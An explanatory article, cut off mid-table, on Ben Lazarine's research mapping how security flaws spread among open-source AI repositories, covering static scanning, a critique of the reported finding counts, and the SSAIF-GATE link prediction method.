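# Auburn University research on mapping security flaws in open-source AI

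## The Auburn report and the problem it addresses

Open-source AI consists of program code, trained models and data that anyone can download, reuse and usually modify. Many developers build AI applications on it because few of them have the money to train a large model or the time to write all the supporting software themselves. A developer who reuses another project's work also inherits its security flaws, often unknowingly, and when the original project fixes a flaw, the fix does not always reach the developer's copy. Some researchers therefore try to map which open-source AI projects draw on which others, so that people who find a flaw in one project know where else to look.

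On 22 October 2026 the Dothan Eagle ran *Auburn professor maps open-source AI to find cyber risks* (2026), a reprint of a release from Auburn University's Harbert College of Business. The headline does not include the professor's name. The researcher is almost certainly Ben Lazarine, an assistant professor of business analytics and information systems at the college, but this is an inference from his staff page and a journal article. The staff page, Harbert College of Business' *Ben Lazarine*, gives his research focus as managing security vulnerabilities in open-source AI software. The article, *Protecting the Linked Artificial Intelligence Repositories on Open Source Software Platforms* (Lazarine, Samtani and colleagues, 2026), presented an algorithm that predicts which AI projects are linked, in order to map how vulnerabilities spread among them.

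The algorithm described in the article finds links between projects, though the headline's phrase "to find cyber risks" suggests that it finds flaws. Somebody still has to look for flaws in the linked projects.

### The researcher

Lazarine first studied online crime. His CV, Lazarine (2026), lists student papers from the University of Arizona on hacker forums, dark-net markets and shops that sell stolen card details. By 2020 he was looking for vulnerable code in software shared by scientific facilities. In 2021 he moved to Indiana University for a doctorate under Sagar Samtani, founding director of the Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Lab at the university's Kelley School of Business. There he studied how vulnerabilities spread from large technology companies' public code, and from 2022 he worked on AI code in particular. Schmitt (2026), in *Harbert welcomes new early-career faculty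 members*, announced his arrival at Auburn on 20 August, two months before the newspaper item.

Some of the Indiana research is used outside the university. According to the Kelley School of Business, Samtani's lab worked with the AI risk management company Robust Intelligence and the American non-profit research organisation MITRE to build the AI Risk Database, which logs risks in open-source AI models. The Auburn staff page lists the database among the industry systems that have incorporated Lazarine's research.

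The work also continues at Indiana without him. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation turned down a $1.2 million proposal, with Lazarine as lead writer, to detect, link and repair vulnerabilities in open-source AI. In September 2026 it gave Indiana $1.18 million for a project with very similar aims, led by Samtani. Darth Sahara (2026) reported the grant in *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях* for the Russian technology site iXBT. Samtani's team will first identify the open models that scientists use most and map their vulnerabilities. It will then build tools that help scientists judge a model's risk, choose a safer one or generate a patch (a small repair to the code). Samtani has expressed concern that a model in a research laboratory could pass intellectual property to outsiders.

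### What an AI application is made of

Much of the material is on two websites, GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub hosts repositories, which are online folders that each contain a project's code, documentation and change history. Hugging Face is the largest model hub, a site for sharing trained models. A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters, set during training. A program has to load the model and give it input before it can do anything.

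In a 2023 talk that Indiana University wrote up, Lazarine described how people ordinarily use Hugging Face. Somebody trains a model for a language task and posts it, and other people build it into their own web applications. Each model has a "model card", a page with information about the model, and visitors can also see how popular it is and look through its files. Lazarine pointed out that Hugging Face does not provide the source code that the developer used to create and train the model. That code may be on GitHub, or it may not be public, so anyone who wants to check a model for vulnerabilities must first work out which code belongs to it.

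A company that wants a chatbot to answer questions about its products might start by downloading a language model from Hugging Face. Its programmers would install a library, a package of ready-made code, to load the model, and perhaps another to search the company's documents. They would also add a serving system, a program that passes users' requests to the model and returns the answers. The libraries need other packages to run, called dependencies, so a programmer who installs five packages may end up with fifty. The company's own code can be a small part of the chatbot's software.

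A flaw anywhere in this software stack can matter, even in parts that have little to do with AI. Brachfeld (2026), in *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems*, reported that University of Maryland researchers found 16 vulnerabilities when they tried a new testing tool on two of the most widely used open-source serving systems. Training a model to behave well does not fix such flaws, because they are in the software around it.

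### How a flaw travels

Code passes from one project to another in several ways. A developer can declare a dependency, which means naming the other project in a list of software to install. They can also make a fork, a full copy of a repository that they can change independently, or paste lines from someone else's file into their own. If the code contains a vulnerability, the project that receives it has an inherited vulnerability.

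An invented example shows how much depends on the route. Suppose that a popular toolkit called Lumen contains this function for loading a saved model:

```python
def load_checkpoint(path):
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return pickle.load(f)
```

The last line creates the security risk. Pickle is a standard Python format for saving objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions for rebuilding the object as well as the data. Python carries out those instructions while it loads the file. An attacker can prepare a file that looks like a model but whose instructions copy the user's passwords to another machine before the model has processed any input. Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources, but people still use the function because it is short and convenient.

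A student is writing a small program, Leafsort, that identifies trees from photographs of their leaves. She needs to load a model, so she copies Lumen's function for this into her own file and renames it `read_weights`. A year later, Lumen's maintainers notice the danger and switch to a file format that holds only numbers.

If the student had declared Lumen as a dependency, her list of requirements would name it, and the next update would bring in the fix unless she had set Leafsort to use only the old version. If she had forked Lumen, GitHub would show the original's name on her repository's page, and she could merge the fix into her copy. But in the scans behind Lazarine's 2023 talk, forks often kept flaws that the original project had since fixed, and their owners often introduced new ones.

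But the student pasted the code, and GitHub doesn't record where pasted code came from. Leafsort's history shows only that she added a file. A search for the name `load_checkpoint` will miss her version. Lumen's maintainers can find forks of their project and public projects that declare it as a dependency, but Leafsort is neither, so they have no way to warn her. She may also have forgotten where the function came from. Lazarine and colleagues treat this as normal in AI software, where new repositories inherit vulnerabilities from each other, "typically lacking any explicit signal".

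A fork, a declared dependency or an address in a model's description is a recorded link, but the connection between Lumen and Leafsort is not recorded anywhere like this. An algorithm could at best infer it from other data, such as the two repositories' contents and contributors, which would make it a predicted link.

A predicted link to Lumen would help the student less than it may seem with this particular flaw, because the pattern is well known and an automated scanner can spot the call to `pickle.load` in Leafsort without a map. The link would still lead the student to Lumen's repair and give Lumen's maintainers one more project to warn. It would be more useful for a newly discovered flaw that no scanner has a rule for yet. The link could also mislead. If the student had borrowed only Lumen's code for drawing charts, the projects would still be linked, but Leafsort would not have the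 loading flaw.

The same gap limits schemes for reporting flaws. An AI flaw in one model could recur across dozens of products that share the underlying technology, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*. The university's Software Engineering Institute and its partners have built FLARE-AI, a platform that lets anyone report an AI vulnerability and sends the report to developers, vendors and government agencies. This solves the problem of where to send a warning, but somebody must still know which products contain the flaw, and for pasted code there may be nobody who does.

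### Findings, vulnerabilities and their labels

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do harm. In AI code, the harm can range from the theft of private data to the theft of a trained model's parameters, as Lazarine, Zhu and colleagues noted in *Suggesting Alternatives for Potentially Insecure Artificial Intelligence Repositories*. A scanner finding is an automated tool's warning that some code matches a risky pattern, and it may or may not point to a vulnerability.

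If the student runs Leafsort on her own laptop and loads only models that she trained herself, an attacker has no opening, and the scanner's warning about `pickle.load` describes a bad habit. If she turns Leafsort into a website where visitors can upload their own models, any visitor can run commands on her server. The line of code and the warning are the same in both cases, but the threat model differs. A threat model is an account of who might attack the software and what they could already do. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects, gives another example in *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026). Some software runs only for users with root access, which is full administrative control of the machine. A report that such a user can take privileged actions doesn't describe a vulnerability, because the user already had that power. Someone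 still has to evaluate each report, which CNCF says takes hours to days.

Security scans can produce far more findings than confirmed problems. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used AI to search six open-source projects for flaws and reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports. Duplicates may account for part of the drop, but a raw count still doesn't show how many flaws attackers could use. This applies to Lazarine's own publications, which tend to use "vulnerability" for what a scanner reports. The total of 6,751,739 vulnerabilities that Lazarine, Pulipaka and colleagues gave in *Collecting, Linking, and Assessing Machine Learning Open-Source Software* is a count of an automated pipeline's output.

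Severity is a rating of how serious a flaw is. The most common scale for known vulnerabilities runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow. A score of 9 or more counts as critical. Scanners also assign their own severity labels, typically low, medium or high. Each pattern in a scanner's rule book usually has a fixed label, so Leafsort would get the same one on the laptop and on the public website.

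Two catalogues help people talk about the same flaw. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one known flaw in a particular product. CVE-2026-124251, for instance, is a critical flaw in WPIDE, an add-on that more than 40,000 sites use with the website software WordPress. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience found it in six hours with the help of two free AI models. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) catalogues types of flaw. Lumen's mistake is of type CWE-502, the loading of untrusted data in a form that can trigger unwanted actions, and a great many CVEs share that type.

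The difference between the catalogues matters for pasted code. If Lumen's maintainers obtained a CVE number for their flaw, the entry would name Lumen and the affected versions, but not Leafsort. A tool that compares a project's declared dependencies with the CVE list would therefore miss the flaw in Leafsort. A scanner that reads the code itself could report a CWE-502 pattern, but could not link it to a CVE or a fix.

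### Where "mapping" comes from

Lazarine's dissertation is titled *Mapping, Measuring, Managing, and Governing Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence in Open-Source Software*. The four verbs come from the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Mapping means establishing what an AI system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong, including in third-party software and data. Measuring means analysing and tracking those risks, with numbers where possible. Managing means deciding which risks to deal with first, and then dealing with them. Governing covers an organisation's policies on AI risk and who is responsible for them, and it applies to the other three.

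Each part of the dissertation addresses one of the verbs. For mapping, Lazarine designed an algorithm that infers hidden links between AI repositories to trace where vulnerabilities may have spread. For measuring, he worked on a search method that suggests alternatives to a vulnerable repository or model and calculates how much switching would reduce vulnerabilities. For managing, he combined a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with a neural network that analyses connections, to automate the repair of insecure AI code from unknown sources. For governing, he used a language model to help tailor policies for handling vulnerabilities to an organisation's circumstances.

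The research fits NIST's scheme loosely in places, especially for "map". NIST's mapping starts from one organisation and covers its purposes, its users and everything it relies on, while Lazarine's starts from a large public collection of repositories and identifies which of them have links. An organisation could find its software on such a map and still not know whether a flaw exposes anyone, because that depends on how it uses the code, as it did for Leafsort.

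The four parts had also reached different stages when Lazarine updated his CV in January 2026. The *Journal of Management Information Systems* had invited the paper on hidden links to a second round of review, and published it later that year. A paper on repair was in its first round of review at another journal. The full study of safer alternatives, which followed a 2024 conference paper, was still in preparation. No title on his list of publications and manuscripts was about policy.

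## Scanning AI code for flaws

Mapping how flaws spread between AI projects requires a collection of projects and some idea of which ones have flaws. Lazarine began gathering both as a doctoral student at Indiana. At a conference in Hawaii in January 2025, Lazarine and colleagues presented a pipeline, a chain of programs that collects AI models and code from Hugging Face and GitHub and runs security scanners on the code. It collected 373,634 models and 39,115 repositories, and the scanners returned 6,751,739 findings.

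The scanners checked only the code on GitHub. The pipeline collected each model's card and other metadata from Hugging Face, mainly to identify its linked repository, but did not scan the parameter files. The collection can therefore include models that nobody has checked for flaws.

### Collecting the code

The search for code begins with research papers. AI researchers often publish the program behind a paper, and many conferences encourage them to. Scripts collected 9,422 papers from 2021 and 2022, most of them from large AI conferences, and extracted the GitHub addresses in them, which led to 3,393 repositories. Other GitHub users had forked these repositories 415,497 times, so a flaw in this code could have reached many more projects.

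The pipeline also starts from Hugging Face, where a program downloads the cards of newly posted models once a month and searches them for GitHub addresses. The pipeline stores each address with its model, so a researcher who finds a flaw in a repository can look up which models it may affect. The cards led to 6,554 different repositories. Many models came with little information; only 56% had an entry for the software library behind them, and 5% had one for the training data.

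Lazarine and colleagues also collected the 111 repositories that Hugging Face publishes on GitHub, all 28,067 forks of those, and 990 more found by searching GitHub for "huggingface". The pipeline then cloned every repository, downloading it with its history, because the scanners work on local files.

Much of this comes from a 2023 study that Lazarine co-wrote, *Assessing the Vulnerabilities of the Open-Source Artificial Intelligence (AI) Landscape*. Kathikar, Nair and colleagues collected about 110,000 models and found GitHub addresses in the cards of 9,562 of them, or about 9%. The share was highest, at 19%, for reinforcement learning models, which learn by trial and error. The team then scanned Hugging Face's own repositories, the forks and the search results. Their counts for these groups exactly match those in the 2025 paper, so about 88% of the 6.75 million findings appear to come from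 the 2023 scan.

It is unclear how far the newer collection improved on the 9%. Lazarine and colleagues write that 241,403 of their 373,634 models, or 11%, had links to GitHub, but those counts work out to 65%. The links they list by type of model add up to only 47,406, or 13%, although the list leaves out some types. If 11% is correct, the pipeline could connect only about one model in nine with any code, rather than most of them, which would limit anyone trying to trace a flaw from GitHub to the models it may affect.

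A GitHub address in a model card may lead to the code that trained the model, a general library for running it, or an earlier project the developer wanted to credit. If 241,403 models do share 6,554 repositories, each repository has about 37 models on average, and some of the repositories are probably general libraries. A flaw in training code may not endanger people who only download the finished model, but a flaw in the code that loads it could affect all of them. Kathikar and colleagues listed sorting the links by type as future work.

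### How a scanner matches a pattern

The pipeline uses static scanners, which examine a program's code without running it. The invented program Leafsort shows how this works. Suppose that the student has added a line to check that the file name has the right ending:

```python
import pickle

def read_weights(path):
    assert path.endswith(".pkl")
    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        return pickle.load(f)
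```

A very simple scanner for two patterns needs only a few lines of Python:

```python
import ast

RISKY_CALLS = {"pickle.load", "pickle.loads"}

def scan(source):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Call) and ast.unparse(node.func) in RISKY_CALLS:
            print(node.lineno, "medium: unsafe loading")
        elif isinstance(node, ast.Assert):
            print(node.lineno, "low: assert used")
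```

The function `ast.parse` turns the text of a program into a syntax tree, which breaks each statement down into its parts. The last line of Leafsort becomes a return statement that contains a function call, and the call has a name, `pickle.load`, and an input, `f`. The scanner goes through the whole tree. Wherever there is a function call, it compares the name with its list, and it also reports every `assert` statement. For Leafsort it prints this:

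```
4 low: assert used
6 medium: unsafe loading
```

The scanner never runs `read_weights` or opens a model file, so it is fast and safe to use on code from strangers. For the same reason, it cannot determine where the model files come from, which decides whether the call is dangerous.

Working on the tree avoids some simple mistakes. A comment that mentions `pickle.load` doesn't produce a warning, because comments are not part of the tree. The student's new name for the function makes no difference either. But this small scanner would miss the call if she had written `from pickle import load` and then `load(f)`. Professional tools track imports and can catch that. They have more trouble with a program that builds a function's name while it runs, since the full name appears nowhere in the code.

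Bandit, the scanner that the pipeline uses for Python, works in much the same way with a far longer list. Its *blacklist_calls* documentation page lists calls that load pickle files as medium severity. Bandit's *B101* describes a separate check for `assert`, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false. Python removes these statements when a program runs in optimised mode, so a website that relies on `assert logged_in` before displaying private data would lose its login check.

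That is a real flaw, though most uses of `assert` are harmless. Programmers write hundreds of `assert` statements in test files to compare a function's output with the expected answer. Bandit reports each one as a low-severity finding unless it is set to skip the check in test files.

The pipeline's other two scanners are Flawfinder, which covers the languages C and C++, and Semgrep, which covers many languages. Together the three have 277 checks for 15 types of flaw:

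- secrets: passwords or keys left in the code, weak encryption, and files that may contain secrets
- insecure functions and settings: unsafe functions and modules such as pickle, outdated libraries, loose file permissions and unprotected connections
- web attacks: careless handling of users' input, commands smuggled into database queries, and two similar problems with web pages and data files
- AI-specific flaws: leaks of sensitive data, and manipulated data that misleads a model

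Only the last group, with two of the 15 types, is specific to AI, and only Semgrep has checks for it. The rest of the scan would be the same for a web shop or an accounting program, which is reasonable because most of the code around a model is ordinary software. But a large number of findings in AI repositories doesn't show that AI code has unusual flaws, or more flaws than other code. Showing that would require running the same scanners on similar projects without AI.

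The checks also change over time. Kathikar and colleagues noted in 2023 that Bandit had none for AI-specific flaws. It now has one for `torch.load`, which loads saved models in PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models. According to Bandit's *B614*, this function can run arbitrary code from an untrusted file, just as `pickle.load` can, unless the programmer restricts it to loading plain numbers. A new scan of a repository that uses `torch.load` could therefore produce more findings even if the repository's code hadn't changed.

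Lazarine and colleagues write that Bandit attaches CVE numbers to its findings, but Bandit's documentation shows CWE labels instead.

### Findings by group and severity

Lazarine and colleagues report the findings for five groups of repositories. The last column here is each group's total divided by its number of repositories.

| Group | Repositories | High | Medium | Low | Total | Per repository |
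|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked from research papers | 3,393 | 47,842 | 32,077 | 244,776 | 324,695 | 96 |
| Linked from model cards | 6,554 | 32,640 | 16,940 | 460,766 | 510,346 | 78 |
| Hugging Face's own | 111 | 689 | 1,096 | 130 | 1,915 | 17 |
| Forks of Hugging Face's own | 28,067 | 537,815 | 472,304 | 4,824,765 | 5,834,884 | 208 |
| Found by searching GitHub | 990 | 5,987 | 7,683 | 66,229 | 79,899 | 81 |
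| All | 39,115 | 624,973 | 530,100 | 5,596,666 | 6,751,739 | 173 |

About 83% of the findings are low severity. Many of these may be `assert` statements, at least in the group from the GitHub search, where 53,786 of the 79,899 findings are labeled CWE-703 (poor handling of unexpected conditions). Bandit gives `assert` statements this label, but other checks may use it too, so the number of `assert` findings could be smaller.

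The most common label in the 2023 scan was CWE-502, the unsafe loading of data, with 667,977 findings. Pickle files are a large part of the reason. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, pickle is the default format for the parameters of PyTorch models, so AI code routinely has to load such files. These findings point to a real way to attack AI software.

The second most common label, with 254,604 findings, is harder to take seriously as a security problem. It covers code that does not automatically "pin" PyTorch's memory, which Kathikar and colleagues describe as a way for unauthorised people to get at data. Pinning keeps data in a fixed place in the computer's main memory so that it can move to the graphics processor faster. It doesn't control who can read the data. Pinning memory badly can slow a program down or cause errors, but most of these findings offer an attacker no obvious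 benefit.

Lazarine and colleagues also compared the groups by their high-severity findings. Repositories from research papers had an average of 14 each, and those from model cards had 5. They suggest that academic code may be less secure than the code behind the models on Hugging Face. That is possible, but the averages don't account for repository size. A repository with three times as much code will usually have more findings even if its developers were just as careful, so findings per thousand lines would be a fairer measure.

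Hugging Face's own 111 repositories have 689 high-severity findings, an average of about 6 each. But according to Kathikar and colleagues, only 45 of them store source code, while the others hold material such as datasets. Dividing the findings among those 45 gives an average of about 15, slightly more than for the academic code.

Lazarine and colleagues write that forks averaged 12 high-severity findings, but the numbers in their table give an average of 19. Both figures are about two to three times the average of 6 reported for the originals, and the researchers suggest that people who fork a repository "either preserve or introduce" serious flaws. Counting only originals that contain code raises their average to 15, which makes the gap small or even reverses it. Leaving out copies of repositories without code would also change the forks' average.

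### Counting the same flaw many times

Forks account for 86% of all findings. A new fork has all the warnings of the original, and the pipeline counts them again.

Suppose an invented toolkit called Lumen has 300 forks, and none of their owners has changed the function that loads models. A scanner reports one unsafe call in Lumen and one in each fork, which makes 301 findings. For Lumen's maintainers, this is a single mistake that they can fix by changing a few lines. It might give an attacker up to 301 targets, but only if people run the copies. Many GitHub users make a fork just to suggest a small change to the original and never touch it again.

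The pickle findings show how large this effect could be. Kathikar and colleagues counted 734 in Hugging Face's own repositories and 661,154 in the forks. If the forks had only copied the originals, all of their findings would come from no more than 734 places in the code. Some are surely in code that the forks' owners added, but the published totals don't show how many.

The overall total also depends on which forks the researchers chose to include. They scanned the 28,067 forks of Hugging Face's repositories, but not the 415,497 forks of the repositories from research papers. If each of those unscanned forks had 96 findings, the average for the research-paper repositories, scanning them would have added about 40 million findings but almost no original code. Leaving out all forks reduces the total to 916,855.

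Two other kinds of duplicates could raise the number further. Bandit and Semgrep both check for pickle, so one line may produce two findings, and Lazarine and colleagues do not describe merging them. Some repositories may also be in more than one group. Tokenizers, a Hugging Face library that splits text into pieces for a language model, is in both the company's own 111 repositories and the GitHub search results.

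The repeats can still be useful. To warn people about a particular flaw, Lumen's maintainers would need a list of the copies that still contain it. That list would have to group the findings by flaw and leave out abandoned copies, and a single total does neither.

### Why forks have more findings than their originals

The forks average 172 low-severity findings each, while all 111 originals together have only 130. Copying therefore cannot explain all of the forks' low-severity findings, because even if every fork were an exact copy of one original containing all 130, the average would be only 130.

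Forks may still have warnings that the originals have lost because Hugging Face's programmers have since cleaned up their code and the forks lack the later updates. But the programmers would have had to remove a great many low-severity warnings from a few dozen repositories, and neither study contains evidence that they did.

Fork owners may also have added code. Some people fork a library to start their own projects, and a few very large projects could raise the group's average. Most forks would then have far fewer than 172 findings. A median would show this, but Lazarine and colleagues give only totals and averages.

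Another possibility is that the team scanned or counted the originals differently, and several details in the published results fit this explanation best. The first is that the forks' mix of severities is much closer to that of unrelated code than to that of the originals. Low-severity findings make up 83% of the total both in the forks and in the unrelated repositories from the GitHub search, but only 7% in the originals.

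Kathikar and colleagues report 164 pickle findings for Tokenizers when they list it among Hugging Face's own repositories, but 26 when they list it as a search result. The team may have downloaded it at different times, or the two counts may not measure the same thing. The fork with the most pickle findings, a copy of Tokenizers, also has 26, although an unchanged copy of Transformers, Hugging Face's best-known library, should have the same 516 as the original.

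A column headed "distinct repositories" also looks doubtful, because it lists 241,207 forks with pickle findings when the scan included only 28,067. The column either counts something else or contains a mistake.

Kathikar and colleagues found the label CWE-703 only in the repositories from the GitHub search, and concluded that the developers of those projects had introduced the flaw themselves. But `assert`, which triggers this label, is so common in Python that it would be very surprising if none of the 28,067 forks of AI repositories used it. The forks' three main labels cover fewer than a million of their 5.8 million findings. The scan may have recorded no label for most of the rest, in which case the absence of CWE-703 from the forks is not evidence of where the flaw began.

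These problems weaken the 2023 talk's finding that forks often keep old flaws and gain new ones, which Lazarine called the team's most interesting trend, according to Indiana University. Comparing totals cannot establish this, especially if the counts for originals and forks are not comparable, though it may well be true, since people do neglect their forks.

A better test would use the repository's history, which records the version at which a fork split off. Researchers could scan that version of the original, its current version and the current fork, all with the same settings. A warning in the current fork that was already there at the split is inherited. If it has since gone from the original, the fork has missed a repair. If it was absent at the split, the fork's owner either added it or brought it in with a later update. The comparison would also show maintainers which forks still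 lack a repair.

### False alarms and missed flaws

A finding may not be a vulnerability, even if the pipeline counts it only once. According to Flawfinder's manual, which Debian publishes online, some of the tool's hits are not vulnerabilities, and it may miss real ones. This general caution doesn't indicate how common either error is.

Researchers usually measure a scanner's accuracy by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of findings that are real vulnerabilities, and recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the scanner finds. Lazarine and colleagues report neither for their collection, so the number of real vulnerabilities behind the 6.75 million findings is unknown. It would be about 68,000 if 1% of the findings were real and 1.35 million if 20% were, with repeats still included in both figures. The pilot by GitHub and Microsoft used other tools, so it cannot supply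 an error rate for these scanners.

Security analysts could estimate precision without a huge effort by checking a few hundred randomly chosen findings by hand. Sampling each scanner and severity level separately would be best, since calls that load a pickle file and `assert` statements in test files are likely to have very different rates of true positives. The analysts would also need a threat model for each project.

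Recall is harder to estimate because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these repositories. Researchers can estimate it by running the scanner on old versions of programs whose vulnerabilities are now public and counting how many it reports. The result would apply mainly to the kinds of flaw in the test. A scanner might find nearly every call to `pickle.load` and still miss most access-control errors, because these often involve no suspicious function.

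Some flaws are visible only when one looks at several parts of a program together. In the website version of Leafsort, for example, the upload form might be in one file and `read_weights` in another. Each file looks ordinary by itself, but together they let a stranger's upload reach the loading function. Kathikar and colleagues note that Semgrep, as they used it, could not follow such connections. It could still flag the call to `pickle.load`, but not show that strangers' files can reach it.

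Dynamic testing, which runs the software and observes what happens, could settle some of these cases. In the talk, Lazarine said it produces fewer false alarms because it shows how a flaw would appear in a working application. A tester could upload to Leafsort's website a harmless file containing an instruction to write the word "test" to the disk. Finding the word on the disk would confirm that the flaw is real.

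The dynamic tools that Lazarine and colleagues had in mind mostly test the model itself. Microsoft's Counterfit, for example, attacks a model with altered inputs to test whether they can mislead it. A static scan of the surrounding code would not normally find that kind of weakness. But the researchers judged such tools unsuitable for scanning models on a large scale, and name the lack of dynamic tests as a limitation. They also want to add more scanners and find better ways to link models to the code used to train them.

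Dynamic testing can also miss flaws, because a test shows only what its particular inputs trigger. Testers must also install each project's dependencies, find inputs that it accepts and isolate it in case it is malicious. That is manageable for a few important projects, but hardly for 39,115 repositories. A static scan could therefore come first and help to choose which projects deserve the extra work. Lazarine and colleagues similarly propose that researchers use the study's findings to predict which flaws will appear when a model runs.

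### The hub since the scan

The collection ended in January 2024. On 28 October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models, more than eight times as many as the pipeline had collected. The site had just over 170,000 models when Lazarine gave his talk in 2023. By December 2026, more than 170,000 models had been derived from a single family, Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026).

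Scanning everything would now be a much larger job, but most of these models have few users. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported Hugging Face figures for the first seven months of the year in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). About 86% of the models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. There were 2.96 million models at the time, so 1.5% was about 44,000.

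This is not much more than the number of repositories the pipeline has already scanned. Researchers who started with the most downloaded models could cover nearly all downloads with a collection of similar size. They would still have to find each model's code, which the pipeline cannot do when the model's card contains no GitHub address.

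## Predicting hidden links between repositories

The pipeline can connect two projects only if somebody has recorded the connection, for instance by putting a GitHub address in a model card. The 2026 paper by Lazarine and colleagues in the *Journal of Management Information Systems* addresses unrecorded connections with SSAIF-GATE, a link prediction algorithm that scores how likely two AI repositories are to be linked. In tests, the algorithm scored higher than the methods the team compared it with, reaching an AUC of 94.8% and an average precision of 96.1%.

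Both numbers measure how well the algorithm ranks pairs of repositories. The paper's abstract gives no count of vulnerabilities found by following predicted links.

### Earlier work on links

Lazarine first studied linked repositories as a master's student in Arizona. In *Identifying Vulnerable GitHub Repositories and Users in Scientific Cyberinfrastructure*, Lazarine, Samtani and colleagues (2020) examined 618 repositories associated with a large, unnamed computing facility for life scientists. They counted two repositories as linked if the same person had contributed to both, which gave 35,703 links, or about 19% of all possible pairs.

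Links based on shared contributors are easy to find in public records, but they are weak evidence of shared code. One person who has contributed to 100 repositories creates 4,950 links, even if they only corrected spelling mistakes in most of them. In addition, more than half of the repositories the team collected were forks. A fork keeps the original's history, so a fork and its original probably had contributors in common from the start.

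The 2020 study sorted repositories into nine groups but did not try to predict new links. An algorithm first turned each repository into a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on its links and its counts of 13 types of scanner findings. The team then grouped repositories with similar embeddings. Because the embeddings included scanner findings, two repositories with similar flaws could end up in the same group even if no code had ever passed between them.

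The silhouette score, which measures how clearly groups separate, was only 0.27, where 1 is ideal, though Lazarine and colleagues describe the groups as well separated. The team also checked the embeddings by using them to rebuild the graph of links. The mean average precision was 0.74 out of 1, which they considered high quality. But the algorithm had learned from these same links, so the result doesn't show that it could find a missing one.

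*Exploring the Propagation of Vulnerabilities from GitHub Repositories* (Lazarine, Zhang and colleagues, August 2022) examined code from major technology organisations. According to his CV, Lazarine presented a workshop paper that October on identifying linked GitHub repositories with self-supervised learning, an approach the 2026 paper also uses. He won a best presentation prize for an April 2024 talk on applying the same method to AI repositories. The group's 2024 conference paper also used embeddings, in this case to suggest alternatives to insecure repositories.

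### How the method works

SSAIF-GATE stands for Self-Supervised AI-Feature Aware Graph Attention Autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the data from that list. If the rebuilt data closely matches the original, the list must contain most of the important information.

A graph autoencoder works on a set of points joined by lines, which here are repositories and their links. It gives each repository a short list of numbers, called a vector, and is trained to reconstruct the links by comparing the vectors. Training therefore makes the vectors of linked repositories more similar. If two repositories with no recorded link then have vectors as similar as those of linked repositories, they may have a link that nobody recorded.

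The abstract does not include SSAIF-GATE's equations. Those below are common, slightly simplified equations for graph attention and graph autoencoders, and SSAIF-GATE's may differ in detail.

Each repository *i* starts with a vector *x_i* of features, such as how often its documentation mentions certain terms. The network then mixes in the features of the repository's neighbours, meaning the repositories with a known link to it:

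```
z_i = sum of  a_ij * W x_j     over i itself and each neighbour j
```

Here *W* is a table of numbers that the network learns during training, and *z_i* is the repository's new vector. The attention weight *a_ij* determines how much repository *j* counts in it. To get the weights, the network calculates a raw score *s_ij* for each neighbour, usually with a small learned function of both repositories' features, and converts the scores as follows:

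```
a_ij = exp(s_ij) / sum of exp(s_ik)     over i itself and each neighbour k
```

The exponential function makes every value positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Raising one neighbour's raw score therefore lowers the weights of the others. Many networks repeat this step, so each node also receives information from its neighbours' neighbours.

SSAIF-GATE's attention mechanism takes account of the AI terms that two repositories share. Terms such as "ResNet", a well-known design for image recognition networks, are more informative than "install" or "license", which appear almost everywhere, but they mainly show that two projects have the same subject. Two teams can write their own ResNet programs from the same research paper and share dozens of terms without sharing any code. Raising *s_ij* for every shared term would therefore raise it for pairs like this too.

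Once every repository has its new vector, the network scores each pair:

```
p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(-(z_i . z_j)))
```

The dot in the formula is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. It is large if the vectors point the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions. The formula turns the dot product into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 does not guarantee that 80% of such pairs are linked, even though the score looks like a probability.

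During training, the network changes *W* and its other learned numbers to reduce a quantity called the loss:

```
L = - sum of log(p_ij)         over known links
    - sum of log(1 - p_ij)     over sampled pairs with no known link
```

The loss is small when known links score close to 1 and the sampled pairs score close to 0. A confident mistake adds much more to the loss than a hesitant one. A known link with a score of 0.5 adds 0.7, while one with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6.

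This kind of training is difficult with AI repositories because few of their links are recorded. The vector for a repository without neighbours contains only that repository's own features. The problem is common in this field. In *Graph Attention-based Adaptive Transfer Learning for Link Prediction*, Lu, Gan and colleagues (2025) identify large graphs with few links as a challenge for existing methods.

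Lazarine and colleagues use self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on practice tasks whose answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label examples by hand. They describe their task as a "multilevel pretext task" that uses several components of the network's structure, but the abstract contains no further detail. Typical tasks of this type include predicting a link that has been temporarily hidden, filling in terms deleted from a repository's features, and deciding whether two repositories belong to the same tightly connected group.

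### An example with four repositories

In the invented example from earlier, the student pasted Lumen's loading function into Leafsort, her program for identifying trees from photographs, and no record connects the two projects.

Suppose there are two more repositories. Fernfinder identifies ferns from photographs and declares Lumen as a dependency, and Chatbox is a chatbot. The student once improved Fernfinder's code and once fixed a typo in Chatbox, so Leafsort shares a contributor with both.

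Each repository has two features, one for terms about images and one for terms about language. A value of 1 means more such terms than average, 0 means about average and -1 means fewer.

| Repository | Image terms | Language terms | Recorded links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumen | 0 | 0 | Fernfinder |
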